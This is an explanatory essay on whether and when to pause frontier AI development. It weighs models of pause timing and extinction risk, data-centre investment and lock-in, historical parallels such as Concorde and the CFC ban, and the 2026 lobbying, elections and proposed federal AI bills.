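Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year overstates the harm of waiting, at least at first. He reports that 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of eight billion. His rate gives the right average lifespan, but it moves many deaths from the distant future into the next few years. At the actual rate, about 1.6 percent of people would lose their chance of a very long life during a two-year delay, so the delay would be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by 1.6 percentage points, or possibly less. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each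 year, two years of waiting cut it by 3.8 points. That makes the delay clearly worthwhile at the actual death rate, but slightly too long at Bostrom's.

Someone who expects 1,400-year lives could therefore accept a 97 percent risk rather than give up superintelligence forever, and still support a two-year pause that makes it a little safer. Counting future generations strengthens the case for delay, since they lose little if superintelligence arrives a few years late but will never exist if humanity dies out. Bostrom made this argument himself in 2003.

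### When would a pause reduce the risk?

All these tests assume that researchers learn something useful during a pause. Bostrom expects them to learn fastest once a developer has a system capable of superintelligence but has not yet released it widely. They could then study the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety work. After a year or so, they would have solved the easier problems and progress would slow. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to move quickly until that point and then pause for months or a few years.

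He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Development could move to the military or to less cooperative countries. A temporary halt could become permanent. Developers could also keep accumulating chips and better algorithms during the pause, creating what researchers call an overhang, and then make a sudden, dangerous leap when the pause ended.

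*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines the overhang in a model of an AI company. The company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. In the model, the chance of permanently losing control of AI at full speed is 75 percent. This figure is a judgement taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is far above most researchers' estimates.

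Gan separates the risk of operating a model each month from the risk of each move to a stronger model. A pause stops those moves, but people keep using the current model. Meanwhile, the company's computing power doubles every six months.

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 percent, even if safety research achieves nothing. The company's early AI is fairly safe to keep running for another year. After the pause, the company has more computing power, so it passes more quickly through the levels at which operating an AI is dangerous. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after month 12.8, because the company then spends a year operating a much more dangerous AI. If computing power did not grow, a pause that taught researchers nothing would raise the risk whenever it began.

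Growing computing power therefore helps in this model, contrary to the usual worry about an overhang. But Gan assumes that each step is equally dangerous however fast the company takes it. This is doubtful, because faster steps leave less time to test each model and learn from its mistakes. If danger rises more than in proportion to speed, catching up quickly could cancel the benefit of an early pause or make the pause harmful.

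The benefits of a pause are much larger if safety research works. With the productivity that Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's figures, a 12-month pause at the start, with research chips moved to safety work, cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. A later pause is noticeably better than an immediate one only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons stop applying to later models. If productivity triples and half the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is month 9.2, which leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

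Bostrom and Gan therefore disagree about timing partly because they make different assumptions about what researchers can learn from weaker AI systems. A late pause also looks better if the developer can contain the new system, since much of the danger in Gan's model comes from operating the system.

Gan also estimates what customers would lose if a regulator promised to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay no advance by more than a year. One policy would keep both promises even if safety research were only 69 percent as productive as he infers, but customers would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If regulators could be sure that research was at least as productive as he infers, the loss would fall to 4.1 percent. If it were less than 57 percent as productive, no policy could keep both promises.

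Waiting can also reveal how dangerous a technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast society should adopt a technology while it is still learning about the risks. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a technology does irreversible damage worth 300, and otherwise it yields 100. Adopting it immediately is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

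on average. If a year's wait would reveal the danger and reduce the benefit to 95, waiting is worth 0.8 × 95 = 76. Immediate adoption beats never adopting, but waiting beats both.

Real evidence arrives gradually, so the best policy in the model from *Regulating Transformative Technologies* is usually to adopt slowly at first and faster later. The published version (2024) also shows that if the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. A more valuable technology can therefore deserve more restraint, even though it is more tempting to adopt.

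### Who has a reason to pay?

A pause can be well worth its cost to society and still be a terrible deal for the company that pauses. Suppose it would cost an AI company $50 billion in profit and lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. For about 340 million Americans, that reduction is worth

340 million × $10 million × 0.001 = $3.4 trillion.

The pause is worth $100 million to the company's 10,000 employees, which is only a five-hundredth of what it costs, while the gain to society as a whole is 68 times the cost.

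Competition weakens the incentive further, as it does for rival states. Jones told Gilson that each AI company may also believe it is safer than the others, which gives it another reason to keep racing. A company with a clear lead could use some of it to pause for safety work without falling behind, and Bostrom considers this kind of pause relatively attractive because it ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

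Governments can change these incentives. Jones suggests taxing AI chips and spending the money on safety research. Acemoglu and Lensman find that policies that treat every industry alike are generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that they favour both taxing machine learning and restricting its use in particular sectors.

A national government has far more reason to act than a company does, since it answers for all its citizens. But it would bear the cost of a pause alone while sharing the added safety with the whole world, and much of that safety would disappear if other countries did not pause too.

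A country's citizens would also disagree about how much risk to take. Under Jones's second assumption, with AI adding 10 percent to consumption each year, someone who consumes half the American average should accept an extinction risk of up to 4 percent a year, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only about 0.8 percent. Bostrom expects old and sick people to gain most from an early launch, because many would not survive a long delay.

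## Does the money already invested in AI lock it in?

Even a government that thought a pause was worthwhile would have to deal with the money that companies and their lenders have already committed to AI. Economists call it lock-in when past choices make it costly or politically hard to change course. How far AI is locked in depends less on the total committed than on how much of it people have already spent and who has promised to pay the rest, though many people assume that an industry can't turn back after spending so much.

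### How large is the building programme?

Five American companies do most of the spending: Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) rose from about $150 billion in 2023 to $381 billion in 2025, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Forecasts for 2026, mostly from the companies themselves, add up to $755 billion. The 2025 total equals 1.2 percent of American GDP, and the 2026 forecast equals 2.4 percent.

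Both percentages divide worldwide spending by the output of one country, so they overstate the share of the American economy that goes into AI. The companies build some of their data centres abroad, and part of Amazon's money pays for warehouses. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a figure of 70 percent for the American share of one kind of data-centre equipment, which it considers roughly in line with where the big cloud companies invest. At that rate, the American part of the 2026 spending would be

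0.7 × 2.4 ≈ 1.7 percent of GDP.

In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) avoid the problem by comparing American investment with American GDP. They work for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. They put spending on data centres and computer hardware factories at about 1 percent of GDP in mid-2025.

Railways took a much larger share of GDP at their peak. Railway investment approached 6 percent of GDP in the early 1870s and averaged 2.4 percent over the 1870s and 1880s, according to an article by the Bloomberg columnist Justin Fox, republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025). The article uses data that the economist Melville Ulmer compiled in 1960. Estimates of peak telecom investment range from 1.2 percent of GDP, in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing* (Slok, 2026), to the 1.5 percent that Wachter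 and Wachter use. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo Moon landings each peaked at 0.4 percent, according to a report for Congress, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009).

The interstate highways are easy to overstate. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, gives them an average of 1.6 percent of GDP between 1956 and 1973. The official accounts in the Federal Highway Administration's *Part III* imply far less. Governments had committed $18.0 billion by the estimate of January 1965 and $28.1 billion by that of January 1968, so the yearly rate was

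($28.1 billion − $18.0 billion) / 3 ≈ $3.4 billion,

or about 0.4 percent of GDP at the time. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure probably covers highways of every kind. Public spending on all highways, including maintenance, peaked at almost 2 percent of GDP in 1959, according to Transport Topics' *CBO Tracks Decline in Infrastructure Investment*. For the total cost of the interstates, the table uses Brooks and Liscow (2019), in *Infrastructure Costs*.

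| Programme | Peak-year share of US GDP | Total, adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | nearly 6% (early 1870s) | no comparable total |
| Interstate highways | about 0.4% (average for 1965–67) | $504 billion in 2016 dollars, federal money only |
| Telecoms | 1.2–1.5% (around 2000) | no comparable total |
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | $22 billion in 2008 dollars |
| Apollo | 0.4% | $98 billion in 2008 dollars |
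| AI, five companies' worldwide spending | 2.4% (2026 forecast) | about $1.4 trillion for 2024–26, not adjusted |
| AI, spending in the United States | about 1% (mid-2025) | no comparable total |

Prices have risen by roughly half since 2008, so the Manhattan Project and Apollo together cost about $180 billion in today's money. The five companies spent more than twice that in 2025 alone.

*The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that AI was on course to fit that description. The Journal relied on a newer estimate by Van Nieuwerburgh, who projects American AI investment of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.6 percent of GDP a year. That share would exceed the railways' average but not their peak. It would also fall short of the housing boom, which Slok says reached 6.6 percent of GDP in 2005. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, Japan's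 commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's mining boom were each more than five times as large, relative to GDP, as the AI boom was in 2025.

Van Nieuwerburgh's projection also counts data centres that nobody has built. In an earlier draft he started from plans that could add up to 200 gigawatts of capacity in the United States. A campus of 200 megawatts, a thousandth of that, costs about $8.2 billion:

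1,000 × $8.2 billion = $8.2 trillion.

He later raised the total to $10.3 trillion. The five companies' spending for 2025 and 2026 comes to $1.1 trillion, so even if all of it counted towards the projection, about nine tenths of the projected money would still be unspent. That unspent money can't lock anyone in yet, except where someone has signed a contract to spend it.

### What the spending says about beliefs

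Companies would not spend this much unless they expected a large return. Wachter and Wachter, a finance professor and an employee of the investment firm Point72, infer from this spending how much more productive the companies must think AI has become.

In their model, a company wants a stock of equipment in proportion to its productivity. If productivity doubles, it doubles its stock. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, in line with a useful life of about four years for chips and servers. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced what wore out, their stock was worth

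$155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion.

Now suppose productivity jumps to J times its old level. Over the next four years, the companies have to replace a quarter of the old stock, expand it to J times its size, and then replace a quarter of the new stock in each of the remaining three years. As a multiple of the old stock, this requires investment of

0.25 + (J − 1) + 0.75J = 1.75J − 0.75.

Wachter and Wachter put investment from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, which is 3.95 times the old stock, so

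J = (3.95 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7.

Nearly half of that investment is their own estimate for 2027, for which no company had issued an official forecast. But the result does not depend much on this estimate. If the companies spent no more in 2027 than in 2026, J would still be about 2.4.

The AI sector made up only about 3 percent of the economy before the jump, so multiplying its output by 2.7 adds about 5 percent to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also allow for two more jumps of the same size, in 2029 and 2030, each with a probability of one half. One of these jumps would bring the gain to about 20 percent, and both would bring it to 58 percent.

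The lower end of the range of 5 to 58 points therefore comes from what companies are spending, while the upper end depends on jumps that have not happened and on a probability of one half, chosen because it expresses the greatest uncertainty. Current investment does not show that anyone expects AI to add 58 percent to GDP.

Wachter and Wachter say that managers believe even the first jump has occurred, but that it may not have. Managers could be caught up in a bubble, as many were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. They could also be competing for a prize that only one of them can win. If five companies each build enough to serve half the market, together they build two and a half times what customers need, although each plan looks sensible on its own. When J is calculated separately for each company, the lowest value is Amazon's, at 2.0, and Oracle's is 6.1. All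 five are therefore acting as if productivity had at least doubled, but they can't all be right about how much of the market they will win.

Cautious managers might also make the opposite error and invest too little. In either case, spending measures the income that companies expect to capture. It does not measure the benefit to society or account for the risk of catastrophe. Spending also depends on what companies expect governments to do. If companies believed that a pause was likely, they would probably build less, so citing their spending as proof that a pause is impossible would be circular.

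### Should money already spent count?

Suppose a company is building a data centre for $100 billion and has spent $60 billion of it. If it can't get that money back, the $60 billion is a sunk cost, and only the remaining $40 billion and the future income should affect what it does next. Say the finished centre would bring in $70 billion, after running costs and in today's money. Finishing is then worth

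$70 billion − $40 billion = $30 billion

more than walking away, even though the project as a whole loses $30 billion. If a pause cut the expected income to $30 billion, finishing would lose another $10 billion, and the company should stop. That would be just as true if it had spent $6 billion so far, as long as $40 billion remained to be paid.

Some of the $60 billion may be recoverable. If another company would pay $35 billion for the half-built site and its chips, only $25 billion is sunk, and selling is worth $5 billion more than finishing in the first case too.

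A government should ignore the $60 billion as well, but it has to count costs that fall on other people. If finishing the centre exposed the public to an expected harm of $35 billion, society would lose $5 billion by letting the company go ahead and earn its $30 billion.

Past spending can legitimately affect whether to continue a project, because it lowers the cost that remains. Before construction began, the centre needed to earn more than $100 billion to be worthwhile, and now it needs to earn only $40 billion. A project that nobody should have started can therefore be worth finishing. Once the centre is complete, it only has to cover its running costs, so a ban on using AI would lose far more value than a ban on new construction. But this is a reason to keep data centres running, which a pause in training would allow.

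### Debts, leases and other promises

Until recently the big technology companies paid for their data centres out of profits. They now spend more than their profits can comfortably cover, and Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS describe a shift towards debt. Loans to AI-related companies from private credit funds, which lend to businesses without going through a bank, grew from almost nothing to more than $200 billion. Aldasoro and colleagues expect these loans to reach $300–600 billion by 2030. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion the companies need from 2025 to 2028.

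A company owes its debt whether or not it finishes the building, so in principle the debt should matter as little as a sunk cost. But a company that stops earning may be unable to pay. Wachter and Wachter write that the five companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. Managers in that position have a strong reason to oppose a pause.

Leases can bind a company without appearing among its debts. Meta sold 80 percent of its Hyperion data centre project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion of the roughly $30 billion cost. Meta will rent the site under five successive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049. It can leave at each renewal, but the joint venture would then put the property up for sale, and Meta would have to pay the difference if it sold for less than a guaranteed minimum.

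A pause would make this way out more expensive, because it would lower the price of every data centre at once. Van Nieuwerburgh cites the rating agency Moody's, which counted about $970 billion in lease commitments at the big cloud companies, $660 billion of it not on their balance sheets. Microsoft's commitments under leases that had not yet begun more than doubled, from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

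Power supply creates similar obligations. A 200-megawatt campus uses as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes, and connecting it can require $400 million of substations and power lines. An operator with a long-term electricity contract may have to pay even when its chips are idle. If an operator without such a contract leaves, the utility has to find someone else to pay for the equipment.

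A sudden halt would also hurt many pensioners and savers with no connection to AI, and politicians will find it harder to impose a loss on them than on five rich companies. Data centres have become a standard holding for large property investors, including pension funds. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that shares in data-centre property companies used to move about half as much as the stock market and now move about as much, so they no longer protect investors much when other shares fall. Fortune (2026) reports that the BIS warned in June that a sharp fall in AI valuations could set off a wider credit crunch. Some lending funds open to ordinary savers were already facing heavy withdrawals.

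They may also fear for the economy as a whole. Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School, where he teaches, that America would "basically be in a recession" without data centres. This seems exaggerated, because most of the computers inside them come from abroad. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025, and Apricitas (2026), an economics newsletter, calculates that AI investment contributed only 0.3 percentage points of that after subtracting imports. A halt in construction would hurt Taiwan's chip industry as well as American builders.

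Earlier investment booms give some idea of the damage. When the booms that Aldasoro and colleagues examined ended, growth slowed by a little over one percentage point on average. The slowdown was largest after the dot-com boom, even though that boom was small relative to GDP. Slok nevertheless describes the recession that followed as the mildest since the Second World War. A government could survive such a slowdown, but few would choose one shortly before an election. Because the industry's debts are growing, the same pause would probably do more financial damage in 2030 than today.

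### Why Britain and France finished Concorde

Concorde is such a famous example of throwing good money after bad that the sunk-cost fallacy is also known as the Concorde fallacy. Spread over the 350 aircraft that industry officials once expected to sell, its development cost would have been about $9 million each. Over the 14 that the manufacturers built for sale, it came to

$3.25 billion / 14 ≈ $232 million each,

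before anyone had paid to build them. The two governments never recovered the development money.

But the fallacy is at most part of the explanation. Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde in a 1962 treaty that had no clause letting either of them withdraw. A new British government wanted to cancel the project in 1964, when most of the money was still unspent. It backed down, partly because France might have sued for damages, which would have been a real cost of stopping. National prestige mattered as well, and ministers in both countries would have had to admit that they had backed the wrong aircraft.

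The United States had also spent heavily on its own supersonic airliner when Congress dropped it, but unlike Concorde's backers, it had no treaty partner. Both programmes had large sunk costs, so their commitments to others better explain the different outcomes. AI companies look more like Concorde's backers in this respect, since they have made commitments to landlords, lenders and suppliers that run for years.

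Even so, the lock-in was limited to one aircraft. Neither Britain nor France replaced Concorde, and their spending did not lead other countries to buy supersonic airliners.

### How long would the lock-in last?

Computer hardware makes up about two thirds of the cost of an AI campus, and it ages quickly. At the rate that Wachter and Wachter assume, the $5.6 billion of equipment in a 200-megawatt campus would be worth

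$5.6 billion × 0.75² ≈ $3.2 billion

after two years and $1.8 billion after four. Willison (2025) quotes the investor Paul Kedrosky: "These are not railroads". As Fox points out, Americans still use some railway infrastructure from 1873 and fibre-optic cable from the 1990s, whereas he doubts that the AI chips of 2025 will be much use in ten years.

An industry with such short-lived equipment has to repeat most of its investment every few years, and each round is a new decision. A cap on computing power could work by letting companies replace only some of their chips as they wear out. The buildings and power connections last longer, so some pressure to fill them would remain. Rapid ageing also makes owners more impatient in the short run, because a chip left idle for two years loses almost half its value while earning nothing. A pause that let companies keep serving customers would largely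 avoid this problem.

Railways were locked in for much longer. The American network grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, well after the investment boom ended. By 2020 only about 93,000 miles remained, because people had turned to cars and lorries. Wachter and Wachter stress that the railways raised productivity enormously before they declined. The money sunk in the track did not keep it in use once there was a better substitute, but the decline took about a century.

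Investors can change their minds much faster than builders can. AI shares, including Nvidia's, fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The falls did not cancel any leases, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, and they get much of their computing power through the big cloud companies, which also increasingly rely on outside money. If investors lose confidence, they can refuse to fund the next round of construction, and the building programme could shrink even if no law restricts it.

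A government might find it easier to impose a pause after such a retreat, since fewer projects would be under way. It would probably find it harder while prices were still falling, because companies struggling to pay their debts would have less money to spend on safety, and ministers would not want voters to blame them for the crash.

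## Can the AI industry block limits on its own products?

AI companies that owe rent and loan repayments have a strong motive to resist limits on their products. Whether they succeed depends partly on who else organises, and social scientists have a well-known theory about which groups do.

### Who has a reason to organise?

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to pursue an interest that all their members share. Members benefit from the group's success even if they did nothing, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Small groups with large stakes have less trouble, because one member may gain enough to pay for the whole effort.

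Suppose a limit on AI would be worth $10 billion to 250 million American adults and would cost five companies $5 billion. That is a gain of $40 for each adult and a loss of $1 billion for each company. If a $100 million campaign would cut the limit's chance of becoming law by 20 percentage points, it is worth

0.2 × $1 billion = $200 million

to each company, so any one of them would profit from paying for all of it. To each adult, preventing the same 20-point drop is worth $8. The companies may therefore win even though the limit is worth twice what it costs.

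The political scientist James Q. Wilson considered who benefits from a policy as well as who pays for it. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he described four kinds of politics:

| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight | Entrepreneurial politics: someone has to rouse the public |
| **Many people pay** | Client politics: the winners lobby quietly | Majoritarian politics: broad public opinion decides |

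Passing a limit on training frontier models would mostly require entrepreneurial politics, because a few companies would bear the cost and everyone would share the added safety. Wilson thought such laws could pass. Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars, for example, helped produce an American law in 1966 despite resistance from car makers. But passing one usually takes a skilled campaigner, a scandal or a disaster.

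On this theory, chip makers should oppose limits most strongly. A developer that pauses may benefit if its rivals have to pause too, but Nvidia sells to all of them and gains nothing from their restraint. Investors with large stakes in AI companies are in a similar position. Businesses that use AI would lose a lot in total, but most have little reason to fight a pause because they would keep their existing tools.

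Workers who fear for their jobs are numerous and scattered, but trade unions can speak for them because the unions already exist for other purposes. Olson thought large groups usually acquired a lobby this way. People who live beside a planned data centre are few and have a lot at stake, so they should organise easily. Safety groups, which depend on conviction and rich donors, are the hardest to explain because nobody can profit privately from a lower risk of catastrophe.

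### How DuPont came to support a ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known case of an industry accepting the end of its own product. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that companies used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

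DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It disputed the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer, but promised in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. American shoppers began to avoid aerosol cans, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most of them. Other propellants and simple pumps worked nearly as well.

CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators. DuPont looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but largely gave up around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely and the substitutes would have cost several times as much as CFCs. In 1980, producers and users of CFCs founded an alliance to oppose further regulation. In 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna that promised cooperation and research but set no limits. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring.

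In September 1986 the industry's alliance and DuPont announced their support for international limits. An environmental group's lawsuit had forced the US government to decide on new rules, so American producers faced limits at home that their foreign rivals might escape. DuPont also thought it could sell substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them.

Suppose a producer earns $40 million a year from CFCs and could earn $60 million from substitutes, but only if customers can no longer buy CFCs, which are cheaper. If it alone stops making CFCs, it loses $40 million a year, but if a treaty makes every producer stop, it gains $20 million.

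In 1987, 24 countries signed a treaty in Montreal that required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a producer could not escape the limits by moving abroad.

DuPont still opposed a complete phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chief executive told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had also declined over the populated northern hemisphere, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Commercial advantage explains DuPont's change of position in 1986 fairly well, but the timing in 1988 suggests that scientific evidence, or the fear of being blamed for ignoring it, mattered too.

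### Which of these conditions does AI meet?

DuPont had less to lose than AI developers do. CFCs brought in about 2 percent of its revenue, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all of theirs from AI. Alphabet and Microsoft have other businesses, but they have invested heavily in data centres.

The CFC makers could also hope for higher profits from selling the replacement, whereas a pause in training would probably squeeze AI developers' profits.

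The evidence of harm was stronger for CFCs than it is for AI. Scientists could measure the loss of ozone, while the chance that AI causes a catastrophe is still a matter of judgement. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring them benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer. The agency expected benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if the United States acted alone. No comparable official estimate exists for a limit on AI.

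AI resembles CFCs in having few producers. A handful of companies train frontier models, and they depend on chips that only a few others can make, so a treaty could use access to chips as leverage, much as the Montreal Protocol used trade. American developers also face a growing number of state laws, which gives them a reason to want one national rule. But no treaty binds their foreign competitors, so, like DuPont before 1986, they have a reason to oppose limits that apply only at home.

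### What the campaign money bought

American AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups. These donors funded opposing campaigns, though the Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter rules on money in politics, treats them as one lobby.

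Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its main funders as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First, which wants binding rules for frontier developers. A third camp, which Gage calls AI populists, used money from technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors to attack candidates for being close to the industry.

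The industry's opponents outspent it on candidates. By 6 November, safety and populist groups had spent $44.4 million, and groups that favoured light regulation had spent $27.9 million. (Another count puts the combined total at $79 million instead of $72.3 million.) Olson's theory predicts that the industry would spend more. A modified version still fits, because much of the safety money came from one company and its staff rather than from the public that would benefit.

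| Network | What it wants | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules that override state laws | Lost all three competitive races it chose; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Populist groups | To make the industry's money a liability | All 11 of their attacks were on candidates who lost |

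Leading the Future's biggest loss was in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million on Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

Party seems to explain these results better than AI does. The Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives, and nearly all the candidates the populists attacked were Republicans. In Florida's 25th district, where Leading the Future backed the Democrat and Public First backed the Republican, the Democrat also won. The 11 attacks also targeted only ten people, because two groups attacked the same Ohio senator.

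A June primary in New York was a better test of the spending's effect because both leading candidates were Democrats. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The industry may have helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Campaign money can influence legislators without swaying many voters, if the legislators fear it will be spent against them next. AI donors copied this approach from the cryptocurrency industry, whose main network, Fairshake, took credit for unseating Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate, but he won. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of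 18 competitive ones. She thinks legislators now have much less reason to fear Fairshake.

AI companies could spend far more next time. Anthropic takes in about $185 million a day, so its $40 million gift equaled about five hours of revenue. But the Ohio result suggests that money has limited effect when voters dislike the people spending it. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

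### Public opinion and data centres

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half thought it that important to compete with China, which is President Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a separate October poll in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

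An opinion matters more to legislators if it affects how people vote. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victory partly to anxiety about AI. But *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI decided few votes outside some local contests. Hashim's reading seems safer, because voters can call any number of issues a major factor.

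Data centres are the exception. Voters opposed them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. The measures, nearly half of which were in Ohio, included temporary halts, permanent bans and limits on tax breaks. Opponents probably sought votes where they expected to win, so the results exaggerate their strength. But a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center found that 70 percent of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area.

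Olson and Wilson would expect this. The neighbours of a data centre bear the noise, the construction and perhaps higher electricity bills, while most of the profit goes elsewhere. They are also a small enough group to organise against the developer. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs has warned that temporary bans might affect about 45 percent of the data-centre capacity that companies plan to add in the United States.

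Local bans are nevertheless a poor substitute for a limit on dangerous AI. They make computing power scarcer and more expensive regardless of how it is used. A developer could satisfy many neighbours with a quieter building and its own power supply, or build in another state or country. TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates* reports Trump saying that communities that reject data centres will end up "backwards and poor".

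### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

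Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the government did not publish the order at the time. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to more safeguards and restored access the next day.

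The episode shows that a product's profits don't prevent a government from stopping it. With one letter, the administration used existing export controls to take two of the world's most capable models off the market without a vote in Congress, even though it opposed slowing AI down. The industry can hold up a bill for years, but it has far fewer ways to resist an order issued on national security grounds.

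The order was still a small test of restraint. It covered two finished models from one company, which could still train others. Customers could turn to rival products or older versions of Claude, so society gave up much less than it would have under an industry-wide restriction. The order also did Anthropic no obvious lasting harm, since the company's revenue kept rising in the following quarter.

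*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, a July 2026 opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That is plausible and, if true, a reason to regulate all developers together. But the government may have got the safeguards it wanted, in which case the threat worked.

The order also shows the weakness of relying on executive power. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the arrangement that followed as a de facto licensing system whose rules the government had still not published in October. Officials who can impose a restriction by letter can lift it just as easily, and outsiders can't tell whether a company earned its release through better safeguards or through connections. Unpublished rules also make quiet lobbying easier, because the public doesn't know what to object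 to.

### Three American bills and a British proposal

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, which the news site Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it arrange evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would do what Leading the Future most wants, which is to override stronger state laws.

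Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It is the only one of the three that would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which comes close to the speed limits that Amodei proposed in November. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

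In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Trahan argues that Democrats can't wait until the 2028 election to deliver AI rules. Her party takes control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The morning after the 2026 midterms, Hashim thought Democrats might hold 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 Senate votes, so they would need four Republicans. He expected a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act to pass within months.

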